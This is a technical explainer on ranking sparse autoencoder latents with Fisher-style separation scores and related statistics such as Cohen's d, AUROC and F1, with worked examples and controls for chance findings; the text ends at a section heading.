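# Fisher-style separation scores for finding concept latents in sparse autoencoders

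## Sparse autoencoder latents and the task of ranking them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of its hidden layer is called a latent. Some latents are active mainly on one recognisable subject, such as a landmark, a language or a kind of programming error, and researchers use them to study what a model represents and to alter its output. The latents are unlabelled, so researchers who want the one for a particular concept have to find it among tens of thousands, sometimes millions.

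Researchers commonly look for a concept's latent by scoring every latent on how well it separates texts that contain the concept from texts that do not, then inspecting the few with the highest scores. The Fisher-style score divides the squared difference between a latent's average activations on the two groups of texts by the spread within the groups. Researchers also use the difference in means, the difference in how often a latent is active, and AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the latent more than a random text without it. All these measures are computed from the same table of activations, so the ranking also depends on how the researcher builds that table.

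### What an SAE computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces one vector of numbers per token. Call such a vector $x$. In the standard design, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, an encoder turns $x$ into a list of latent activations $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

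A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from the list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so activations are never negative. Each latent has one column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and the decoder adds up these columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, which makes the code sparse. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

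The dictionaries are large. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents a suite of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for its own language models. For Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the SAEs have about 64,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they were never active over ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so are still too many to read through by hand.

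### Building the two sets

A known concept is one that the researcher can state before looking at the SAE's latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the example "Does this text mention dogs?" in *Position*. An SAE is an odd choice if the only aim is to detect mentions of dogs. *Position* reviews a test on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Ranking the latents, however, gives the researcher a single latent to read, monitor or manipulate.

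The quickest way to search is to run one prompt, such as a sentence about a dog, and see which latents are most active on the word "dog". Templeton and colleagues did this for "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The top latent responded to that landmark. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to the names of famous landmarks. One prompt is not enough to distinguish these latents, and on many prompts the most active latents relate to punctuation or syntax.

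Researchers can also search automatic labels for "dog". A second language model writes each label, a short description based on the texts that activate the latent most. The label can therefore misdescribe the latent's weaker activations. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* makes this objection to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", because most of that latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge.

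Contrastive search, which includes the Fisher-style score, starts from two sets of texts. The positive set contains texts that mention dogs, and the negative set contains texts that do not. The negative set matters as much as the positive one. When Templeton and colleagues searched with images, they found latents that were strongly active on almost any picture. When they discarded every latent that was also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge latent moved to the top for a picture of the bridge. For dogs, texts about cats and horses are more useful negatives than texts about tax law, because a latent for animals in general would also separate dogs from tax law.

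The positive set needs varied wording. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the latents that were active on the noun alone. If every positive text says "the dog", the top-ranked latent might therefore be inactive on "a small brown dog".

The researcher then runs each text in the sets through the model and the encoder and records every latent's activation on every token. For a thousand texts of 200 tokens each and an SAE with 65,536 latents, this gives about 13 billion activations. If 50 latents are active per token, only 10 million of these are nonzero.

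### Pooling over tokens

A score that compares texts needs one number per latent for each text. Pooling produces that number from the latent's activations on the text's tokens, usually by taking their maximum or mean.

Suppose a dog latent has an activation of 8 on the word "dog" and zero on everything else. In a 20-token sentence that contains the word once, its mean activation is 0.4. In a 400-token news story that contains the word once, the mean is 0.02. A latent with an activation of 0.5 on every tenth token, say on commas, has a mean of 0.05 in both texts, so it ranks above the dog latent in the longer one. Using the maximum activation avoids this problem, because the dog latent's maximum is 8 in both texts.

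The maximum has a different defect: it grows with the length of the text. If a latent is active on a share $r$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it is active somewhere in a text of $N$ tokens is

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

In the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token, the average $r$ is 0.0015. A latent with this rate has about a 14% chance of being active at least once in a text of 100 tokens and a 78% chance in a text of 1,000. If the dog texts are 1,000-token articles and the negatives are 100-token posts, an average latent unrelated to dogs will be active in about 78% of the positives and 14% of the negatives. Real activations cluster within texts, so the true figures are lower, but the bias is in the same direction. Cutting all texts to a common length removes most of it.

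Evidence on which choice works best is mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods on a model's raw activations for detecting environmental, social and governance content. Using only the last token worked best for environmental content, and taking the maximum over tokens worked best for the other two. For SAE latents, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) summed each latent over the tokens and converted each sum to on or off. Classifiers built on these binary values beat those built on the model's hidden states or on word counts, though keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents per token did better in some settings.

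When the concept's location is known, pooling can be limited to that location. *ESSI* (2026), which works on an image model, averages each latent only over the region that shows the concept. An earlier method averaged over the whole picture, which mixed in background that pictures of many concepts share. The equivalent for text would be to pool only over the tokens that refer to the dog, but someone would have to mark those tokens.

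### Scoring and inspection

Scoring the latents takes relatively little compute. Each latent now has one list of numbers for the positive texts and one for the negative texts. Its score depends only on those two lists, so each latent can be scored separately. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 labelled tasks by fitting a one-variable classifier to each latent and keeping the best. *Qwen-Scope* describes the simpler practice of comparing each latent's two average activations and taking the latents with the largest differences.

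The researcher then reads texts that activate the top few latents, preferably texts from outside both sets. Some of these latents may rank highly by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) criticises the usual practice of correlating thousands of latents with labels without correcting for the number of comparisons. Suppose there are five positive and five negative texts of 100 tokens each, and 32,768 latents that are each active in 14% of texts whatever the subject. The chance that a given latent is active in all five positives and none of the negatives is about 1 in 38,000, so on average 0.9 latents in the dictionary would separate the sets perfectly without having anything to do with dogs. With ten texts in each set, the expected number drops to about 0.00002. Imperfect separators are much more common, and the simplest way to check them is to test them on a new pair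 of sets.

### A spike at zero and a long tail

With 50 of 32,768 latents active per token, the average latent is zero on 99.85% of tokens, and even after max pooling over 100 tokens it is zero in about 86% of texts. The remaining values are positive and form a right tail with no fixed upper limit. Published histograms often leave out the zeros. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a histogram for a latent about food that shows only non-zero activations.

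The share of texts on which a latent is active is its firing rate, $p$ in the positive set and $q$ in the negative set. Let the activation, when the latent is active, have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Over the whole positive set, zeros included, the mean and the variance are

$$\mu = p\,m, \qquad \sigma^2 = p\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,m^2,$$

and the same holds for the negative set with $q$ in place of $p$ and that set's own $m$ and $s$. The first term of the variance reflects how much the activation varies while the latent is on. The second reflects the switching between on and off. Suppose the dog latent is active in 2% of the negative texts, with $m = 3$ and $s = 1.5$. Its variance there is 0.22, and the switching accounts for four fifths of it. For a sparse latent, then, the "spread" of the negative set is largely a measure of how often the latent is active there.

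The strength of a latent's activation also indicates how well a text fits the latent's proposed meaning. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate this fit for about a thousand activating texts per latent, strongly activating texts fit well and weakly activating ones less well. The bridge latent's strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other monuments and San Francisco sights.

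Some latents do not have this shape. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, for which the spike is much smaller. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) plots selected latents on news articles from four subject classes and finds roughly bell-shaped distributions. The four distributions overlap completely for some latents and are clearly separated for others. A mean and a variance fully describe a bell curve, but they describe a spike with a tail much less well, and most latents in the dictionary have a spike with a tail.

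### What a ranking should find

The goal is to find a clean concept latent, meaning one that is active on nearly all instances of the concept and on little else, including on inputs outside the test set. For the concept of dogs, recall measures the first property as the share of dog texts on which the latent is active, and precision measures the second as the share of the texts that activate it that mention dogs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) turns each latent into an on-off signal, compares it with human labels and picks the latent with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

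Precision depends on how common the concept is, which a balanced test set does not show. Suppose the dog latent is active on 95% of dog texts and 2% of other texts. With equal numbers of each, 98% of the texts where it is active mention dogs. In a collection where one text in a thousand mentions a dog, under 5% do. The latent and any score computed from the test set are the same in both cases. This is why the definition also covers text outside the test set, and why a latent can look like a bridge latent in a hand-picked comparison even though most of the tokens it is active on are about other things.

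Recall is harder to measure because it requires examples of the concept chosen without looking at the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that many latents are inactive even on shortened versions of their own activating texts. The study kept only latents that had enough examples and stayed active on at least 90% of the shortened texts. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, these filters removed 51% of latents from SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million. A latent may miss instances of a concept partly because the SAE has divided the concept among several narrower latents, or because a more specific latent activates instead of a general one.

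People use rankings of latents to answer three different questions: whether a latent distinguishes the two sets of texts, whether it represents the concept, and whether changing it changes what the model writes. A separation score addresses only the first, and ruling out chance requires checking the result on new texts.

A latent in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the second. It was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. If the two sets had been programs with and without such misspellings, the latent would have scored well and "typo" would have seemed the obvious label. Templeton and colleagues tested it further and found that it was also active on the same bug in two other programming languages and on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt, but inactive on a typo in English prose. They concluded that it represents errors in code, which no score on the original two sets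 could have shown.

Answering the third question requires an intervention, such as adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations or removing the latent's contribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics of naturally occurring activations and outputs, including class-mean differences, do not in general determine what an intervention will do. Templeton and colleagues found a mismatch between activation and effect on a single prompt, an example they call somewhat cherry-picked. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

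## The Fisher-style score and its variants

The Fisher-style score comes from a method that R. A. Fisher published in 1936 for telling two groups apart by several measurements. The method finds the weighted sum of the measurements that best separates the groups. The score of a single latent is the special case with only one measurement. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) cites Fisher's paper and ranks the latents of SAEs for two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, by "Fisher score". Its tasks include separating clean speech from noisy speech and recognising emotion.

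### Fisher's discriminant in one dimension

After pooling, each text has a vector $z$ with one number per latent. Let $\delta$ be the mean of $z$ over the positive set minus its mean over the negative set. Let $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ be the covariance matrices of the two sets, which hold the variance of each latent on the diagonal and the covariances between latents elsewhere. A vector of weights $w$ turns each text into a single number, $w^\top z$. Fisher's criterion, as Martínez-García, Rubio-García and colleagues (2025), in *Optimised Feature Subset Selection via Simulated Annealing*, write it, is in this notation

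$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \delta)^2}{w^\top S\, w}, \qquad S = \Sigma_+ + \Sigma_-.$$

The numerator of $J$ is the squared difference between the two sets' means, and the denominator is the sum of their variances. Multiplying $w$ by ten doesn't separate the sets any better, and it leaves $J$ unchanged because the numerator and denominator both grow a hundredfold.

The best weights follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

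$$(w^\top \delta)^2 \le (w^\top S\, w)(\delta^\top S^{-1} \delta).$$

So $J$ can never exceed $\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta$, and it reaches that value when $w$ is proportional to $S^{-1}\delta$.

To score one latent alone, set every other weight to zero. The numerator becomes $w_j^2(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^2$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are that latent's means on the two sets, and the denominator becomes $w_j^2(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)$. The weight cancels, which leaves

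$$F = \frac{(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}.$$

Computing the score requires no optimisation. It takes only the number of texts in each set and, for each latent, the sum of its activations and the sum of their squares within each set.

Scoring latents one at a time ignores their covariances. If the latents are uncorrelated within each set, $S$ is diagonal and the maximum of $J$ is the sum of the individual $F$ values. This does not hold for correlated latents, and two identical latents with $F = 1$ each reach only 1 together. A latent with $F = 0$ can also be useful in a pair. For example, if a dog latent is also active on commas, subtracting a pure comma latent from it removes some of its variance. Martínez-García and colleagues score whole subsets of variables for this reason. Ignoring covariances matters less to someone who wants a single latent to read, but the ten latents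 with the highest $F$ may be near-copies of each other.

### Latents that switch on at a fixed strength

The formula is easiest to read for a latent that has only two values, zero and a fixed strength $a$. If its firing rates are $p$ and $q$, its means on the positive and negative sets are $pa$ and $qa$ and its variances are $a^2p(1-p)$ and $a^2q(1-q)$. Every term in $F$ contains $a^2$, so it cancels:

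$$F = \frac{(p-q)^2}{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}.$$

Take four such latents, with the difference in means and the summed variances worked out for each:

| Latent | $p$ | $q$ | Strength | Mean difference | Summed variances | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 5.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 | 4.00 | 192 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.0055 | 5.25 |

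A and D are active on the same shares of texts and get the same score, although A is ten times as strong. B is very strong but active on almost as many negatives as positives, so its score is close to zero.

C is never active on a negative text, yet its score is about a twentieth of A's. When $q = 0$ the formula reduces to $p/(1-p)$, so a latent with no false alarms must be active on 84% of the positives to match A. If C marks one breed of dog perfectly, it will have a far lower $F$ than a latent that covers most dog texts with some errors.

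The formula also gives the same value if $p$ is replaced by $1-q$ and $q$ by $1-p$. A latent that is active on every positive text and on 80% of the negatives therefore scores 0.25, the same as C, even though C has perfect precision on the test set and poor recall, while this latent has perfect recall and is active on nearly every text. Researchers should therefore look at $p$ and $q$ as well as $F$.

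Real latents vary in strength while they are on. Suppose the strength has the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in both sets. The denominator then gains a term:

$$F = \frac{(p-q)^2}{p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (s/m)^2(p+q)}.$$

If latent A had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, like the dog latent in the earlier variance example, its score would fall from 5.25 to 1.93, even though it would still be active on exactly the same texts. The score would be lower only because some mentions activate the latent more strongly than others, which for many purposes does not matter.

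### The lost sign and the added constant

Squaring the difference removes its sign. A latent that is active on 5% of dog texts and 90% of the other texts also scores 5.25. If the negatives are texts about cats, latents for cats will appear near the top of the ranking alongside those for dogs. Researchers can keep the sign of the mean difference and drop latents with a negative one, unless they also want to know what distinguishes the negative set.

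The score is undefined for a latent that does not activate on any of the texts, because both the numerator and the denominator are zero. This is common because large SAEs can contain many dead latents. Programs usually add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which gives these latents a score of zero.

The constant has the units of a squared activation, so its effect depends on the size of the latent's activations. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, A's score falls only from 5.25 to 5.16, but D's drops to 1.86, because the constant is nearly twice D's summed variances and under 2% of A's. A value such as $10^{-8}$ would leave both scores practically unchanged. A researcher who wants a larger constant to lower the scores of latents with tiny variances can set it to a fixed fraction of each latent's overall variance, which keeps the score independent of scale.

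### Fisher information is something else

In statistics, "Fisher score" can also mean the derivative of a log-likelihood. For a probability model $p(x \mid \theta)$ with a parameter $\theta$, Fisher information is the average square of that derivative:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x \mid \theta)\right)^2\right].$$

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a parameter, and its definition involves no positive or negative set. *Probabilistic Autoencoder using Fisher Information* (2021) describes FisherNet, an autoencoder based on this quantity, so a literature search for "Fisher" and "autoencoder" will return work on both Fisher information and Fisher-style separation scores.

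For a normal distribution with known variance $\sigma^2$, the Fisher information about the mean is $1/\sigma^2$. If a latent's activations on both sets of texts are normal with this variance, $F$ equals half the squared mean difference times the Fisher information. This relation does not hold for latents in general.

### Four familiar statistics with the same ranking

When there are equal numbers of positive and negative texts, $F$ gives latents the same ranking as several better-known statistics. Let $n$ be the number of texts in each set and let $\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.

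Cohen's $d$ divides $\Delta$ by the pooled standard deviation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use it as their main measure in a search for latents that mark step-by-step reasoning. They pool each latent by its maximum over the tokens and keep the 100 latents with the highest $d$. Their pooled variance weights each set by its size:

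$$s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_+ - 1)s_+^2 + (n_- - 1)s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}.$$

When the sizes are equal this is the plain average of the two variances, so

$$d^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2} = 2F.$$

The $t$ statistic divides $\Delta$ by its estimated standard error, which for equal sets is $s_{\text{pooled}}\sqrt{2/n}$. Squaring gives

$$t^2 = \frac{n\,\Delta^2}{2\,s_{\text{pooled}}^2} = nF.$$

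Analysis of variance (ANOVA) also produces a statistic named F, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. With two groups of size $n$, the between-group part is $n\Delta^2/2$ and the within-group part is $s_{\text{pooled}}^2$. Their ratio is again $t^2$, which equals $n$ times the Fisher-style score.

For the correlation $r$ between activation and label, code the labels as 1 and 0. The label has variance $1/4$ and its covariance with the activation is $\Delta/4$. The activation's total variance is the average variance within the sets plus $\Delta^2/4$. With $V = \sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2$,

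$$r^2 = \frac{(\Delta/4)^2}{\tfrac14\left(V/2 + \Delta^2/4\right)} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2V + \Delta^2} = \frac{F}{F+2}.$$

This last identity uses variances that divide by $n$, while $d$ and $t$ conventionally use variances that divide by $n-1$. The choice scales every latent's $F$ by the same factor, a 2% change when $n = 50$, so it doesn't affect the order.

Each of these expressions rises whenever $F$ rises. With 50 texts per set, latent A has $F = 5.25$, $|d| = 3.24$, $t^2 = 263$ and $|r| = 0.85$, and any latent that scores higher on one of these scores higher on all of them. Their agreement on a balanced dataset is therefore not evidence that the ranking is right. $d$ and $r$ have conventional scales for small and large effects, while $t^2$ grows with the amount of data.

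### Unequal numbers of positive and negative texts

Negatives are usually easier to collect than positives, so the two sets often differ in size. Cohen's $d$ and $F$ then no longer agree, because $F$ weights the two variances equally whatever the set sizes, while the pooled variance in Cohen's $d$ is mostly the variance of the larger set.

If one latent is active on half of the positives and no negatives, and another is active on 95% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, both at fixed strength, their $F$ values are 1.00 and 1.64. The second latent therefore ranks higher, and $d$ gives the same order when the two sets are the same size. With 100 positives and 900 negatives, $d$ is about 3.2 for the first latent and 1.5 for the second. The order reverses because the first latent has no variance on the negatives, which now have 90% of the weight in the pooled variance.

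For given set sizes, the absolute value of the ordinary $t$ statistic, the ANOVA statistic and the squared correlation all rise with $|d|$, so they order the latents here the same way $|d|$ does. Welch's version of the $t$ statistic, which does not pool the variances, differs from $F$ in the opposite direction. It divides each variance by the size of its own set, so the variance of the smaller set counts for more. Its square is 100 for the first latent and about 600 for the second.

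Even the name "Fisher score" covers two formulas. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it for any number of classes as

$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k n_k \sigma_k^2},$$

where class $k$ has $n_k$ examples and $\mu$ is the mean over all of them. For two classes of equal size this is $F/2$. For two unequal classes it ranks latents as $d$ does, so two papers that both report a Fisher score could order the same latents differently. This version is also the natural choice for a task with more than two classes, such as distinguishing several emotions.

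Equal weights have a practical advantage in a search with one positive and one negative set, because the number of negatives often depends only on how many the researcher gathered. Adding more negatives of the same kind makes the estimate of $F$ more precise without changing the value being estimated, whereas with $d$ it also changes that value.

### Dividing by variances without squaring the difference

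Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, rank latents with a formula that looks very similar to $F$. Their method, SDCV, multiplies the activations of the top-ranked latents by a constant, rebuilds the model's activations from them, and computes a steering vector from the result. The vectors generally steered better than those from the unmodified activations. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, reimplemented the method as a baseline and writes the score as

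$$\frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}.$$

The numerator is not squared, so the units no longer cancel. If all of a latent's activations double, the difference doubles, the variances quadruple and the score halves. Both papers describe the denominator as a standard deviation, which would make the score unitless, but their formulas use variances.

The SDCV score equals $F$ divided by the absolute mean difference. Of the four latents above, A scores 3.09, B 0.021, C 0.25 and D 30.9. D scores ten times as high as A only because it is ten times weaker. Poor separators can also score higher than A if they are weak enough. A latent with a strength of 0.2 that is active on 50% of the positives and 20% of the negatives has an $F$ of 0.22 but an SDCV score of 3.66.

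In an SAE with ReLU activations, this scale can be arbitrary. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias and doubling its decoder direction doubles its SDCV score without changing the reconstruction. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. A latent's strength is then the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. Weaker latents therefore contribute less when they are active, which makes a preference for them harder to justify.

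The preference matters more when the method keeps fewer latents. Zhao and colleagues tried keeping between 50 and 50,000 of the 131,072 latents in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. At the upper end, the method keeps more than a third of the dictionary, so the order near the top is unimportant. For Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, they kept only 50 or 100, so a few dozen weak latents could take the place of stronger ones. These would do limited harm to a steering vector based on the difference in means, because each latent enters that vector in proportion to its own mean difference. D would add a tenth as much as A. The lost sign is also harmless there, because the difference in means restores it. Neither safeguard applies when someone wants to read the single best latent.

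### Dividing by summed standard deviations

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, describe a monitor that can interrupt a language model's output as soon as it becomes unsafe. To choose which latents to watch, they pool activations by the maximum and compute

$$u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma_+ + \sigma_-},$$

with unsafe texts as the positive set. They typically keep the top 32 latents. The score has no units and keeps its sign, so latents that mark safe text fall to the bottom.

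For two bell-shaped distributions, $u$ determines the error rate of a detector whose threshold is $u$ standard deviations above the negative mean, at $\mu_- + u\sigma_-$. By the definition of $u$, this threshold is also $u$ standard deviations below the positive mean, at $\mu_+ - u\sigma_+$, so the detector makes errors at the same rate in both sets. Latents A and D both have $u = 1.64$, which for bell-shaped distributions corresponds to 5% errors in each set. But A is an on-off latent, and its actual errors are 10% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. The scores of B and C are 0.20 and 0.50.

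The square of $u$ always lies between $F/2$, when the two standard deviations are equal, and $F$, when one of them is zero. The two scores can therefore rank a pair of latents differently only if their $F$ values are within a factor of two of each other. A latent that is active on 80% of the positives and on no negatives has $F = 4$, below A's 5.25, but its $u$ is 2.0, above A's 1.64. Using the summed standard deviations thus raises the rank of latents that are inactive on the negative set. Fang and colleagues want this because a latent that signals danger should be near zero on safe text.

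They also report that Pearson correlation, F1 and mutual information gave highly consistent rankings. Agreement with Pearson correlation is weak support, because on balanced sets $r^2$ increases with $F$, and $u^2$ is within a factor of two of $F$. Agreement with F1 or mutual information is stronger support, since neither is a function of the means and variances.

### Variances near zero and outliers

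The denominator is an estimate, and it can be a poor one for sparse latents. For example, a latent that always fires at the same strength, and is active on 98% of positive texts and 2% of negative ones, has a true $F$ of 23.5. In a sample of 50 texts per set, there is a 13% chance that it is active on all 50 positives and none of the negatives. Both sample variances are then zero and $F$ is infinite, whereas one exception in either set would make it finite. Since real activations vary in strength, the score would usually be very large rather than infinite, but the order among the best few latents would still depend heavily on which texts were sampled.

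Adding $\varepsilon$ makes these scores finite but not more informative. When both variances are zero, the score becomes $\Delta^2/\varepsilon$, so perfect separators are ranked by the size of $\Delta$. Using more texts, particularly difficult negatives, is a better way to distinguish between these latents.

Outliers can lower the score by increasing the spread. Zhao et al. and Fang et al. both justify dividing by the spread partly as protection against latents with a few extreme activations. This works when a latent has no other activations. For example, a latent that is active on one of 50 positive texts and no negative texts has an $F$ of about 0.02 whether that activation is 2 or 2,000.

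But a single extreme value can also give a good latent a low score. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on 45 of the 50 positives and zero on everything else, which gives $F = 9$. If one of those 45 activations rises from 2 to 50, the mean on the positive set rises from 1.8 to 2.76, but the variance rises from 0.36 to 45.9, and $F$ falls to 0.17. The latent still activates on the same 45 texts, and one of them is now easier to distinguish from the negatives.

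Transforming the activations before scoring reduces the problem. Replacing each activation $z$ with $\log(1+z)$ raises this latent's score to $F = 3.9$, and converting activations to on or off returns it to 9. But the on-off version counts weak activations, which are often off-topic, the same as strong ones. The logarithm makes $F$ depend on scale again, because it compresses strong latents more than weak ones.

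### The best of many unrelated latents

Some unrelated latents will score highly by chance, as in the earlier example with five texts per set, and we can estimate how highly from $t^2 = nF$. Suppose there are 50 texts per set and 65,536 independent latents, all unrelated to the concept and roughly normal in distribution. Each latent's $t$ then follows the $t$ distribution with 98 degrees of freedom, and on average one of the 65,536 will have $|t|$ above about 4.55. The highest $F$ by chance is therefore about $4.55^2/50$, or 0.4, and the corresponding $|d|$ is about 0.9. This counts as a large effect by the usual convention, which Ma and colleagues follow and which sets the threshold at 0.8.

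At this sample size, latent A, at 5.25, is far above the range of chance, while C, at 0.25, is well inside it. C would be active on ten of the 50 positives and none of the negatives, a pattern that chance can produce when many latents are compared. If all 65,536 latents were each active on ten of the 100 texts at random, about 39 would have all ten in the positive set.

The chance maximum depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of latents. The same calculation gives an $F$ of about 3.4 with ten texts per set and about 0.04 with 500. At 50 texts per set, going from 65,536 latents to a million raises it only from about 0.4 to a little over 0.5. These values are rough guides because real latents are correlated, which lowers the maximum, and most have a spike at zero and a long tail, which can make the normal calculation badly wrong in small samples.

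The simplest protection is to recompute $F$ for the top few latents on a second, held-out pair of sets. A latent that reached 0.4 by luck will average about 0.02 on 50 new texts per set. The second score is also a fairer estimate for latents that do respond to the concept, because ranking favors latents whose first scores were high by luck. Guo and colleagues apply the same principle to interventions by selecting sets of latents on training folds (separate portions of the data) and removing those latents on held-out prompts.

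The held-out texts have to be independent of the first ones. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained SAEs on models that design and fold proteins and looked for latents that mark proteins involved in disease or poisoning. For an early layer of the design model, classifiers built on the latents had an average AUROC of 0.72 when proteins were assigned to cross-validation folds at random, but 0.60 when related proteins were kept in the same fold. This suggests that some of the apparent success came from recognising protein families. For dog texts, the equivalent precaution is to put all texts by one author, or all texts written from one template, on the same side of the split.

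Label permutation uses the data to estimate how high the top score would be by chance. The researcher shuffles the positive and negative labels, recomputes $F$ for every latent and records the highest value. After a thousand shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima serves as the threshold. If no latent were related to the concept, the highest score would exceed it only about 5% of the time. The method does not assume a normal distribution, and it preserves the correlations between latents because the table of activations stays the same. The model and the SAE do not have to run again. If the texts come in matched pairs, such as one sentence with "dog" and the same sentence with "cat", the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs.

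The remaining option is to test each latent for significance and correct for the number of tests. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of latents. With 65,536 latents, a 5% error rate and 50 texts per set, the threshold is an $F$ of about 0.56, assuming normality. Yu and Olson used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on 12,288 latents. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/12{,}288$, and accepts the first $k$ latents. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted latents should then be false discoveries. Their p-values came from the Mann–Whitney test, which is insensitive to outliers because it compares the order of the activations rather than their means.

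About 70 latents passed the corrected test in the early layer and about 340 in a later one. Without the correction, about 614 latents would have passed a 5% threshold by chance. But the correction does not remove the upward bias in the best latent's score, and the test treats related proteins as independent evidence.

With enough texts, very weak latents also pass a significance test. Suppose a latent has the same activation whenever it is active, and is active on 53.5% of positive texts and 46.5% of negative ones. Its $F$ is about 0.01, but with 5,000 texts per set its $t^2$ is about 50, which is above the Bonferroni threshold for 65,536 latents. A significance test is therefore useful for discarding latents, but the remaining ones should be ranked by $F$ on held-out texts rather than by p-value.

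## How other measures rank the same latents

Ranking latents by a measure other than the Fisher-style score can put a different latent first, even with the same activations. The measures disagree on the four on-off latents from the last section. A and D are both active on 90% of dog texts and 5% of other texts, A at a strength of 2 and D at 0.2. B is active on 60% of dog texts and 40% of other texts, at a strength of 20. C is active on 20% of dog texts and no other texts, at a strength of 5.

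For such latents every measure becomes a formula in $p$, $q$ and the strength $a$:

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-style score $F$ | $\frac{(p-q)^2}{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}$ | 5.25 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Mean difference | $a(p-q)$ | 1.70 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Share of total activation | $a(p-q)/100$ | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0017 |
| Firing-rate difference | $p-q$ | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
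| AUROC | $\frac{1+p-q}{2}$ | 0.925 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| F1, balanced classes | $\frac{2p}{1+p+q}$ | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | $H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$ | 0.62 | 0.029 | 0.108 | 0.62 |

For the share of total activation, we assume that the mean activations of all the latents in the SAE add up to 100 in each set. In the last row, $H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$.

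Only the two measures that depend on strength separate A from D, and only those two rank B first. The others all rank A and D highest but differ in how they order B and C. In a dictionary with no latent like A, that order would determine which latent the search picks.

### Measures that depend on strength

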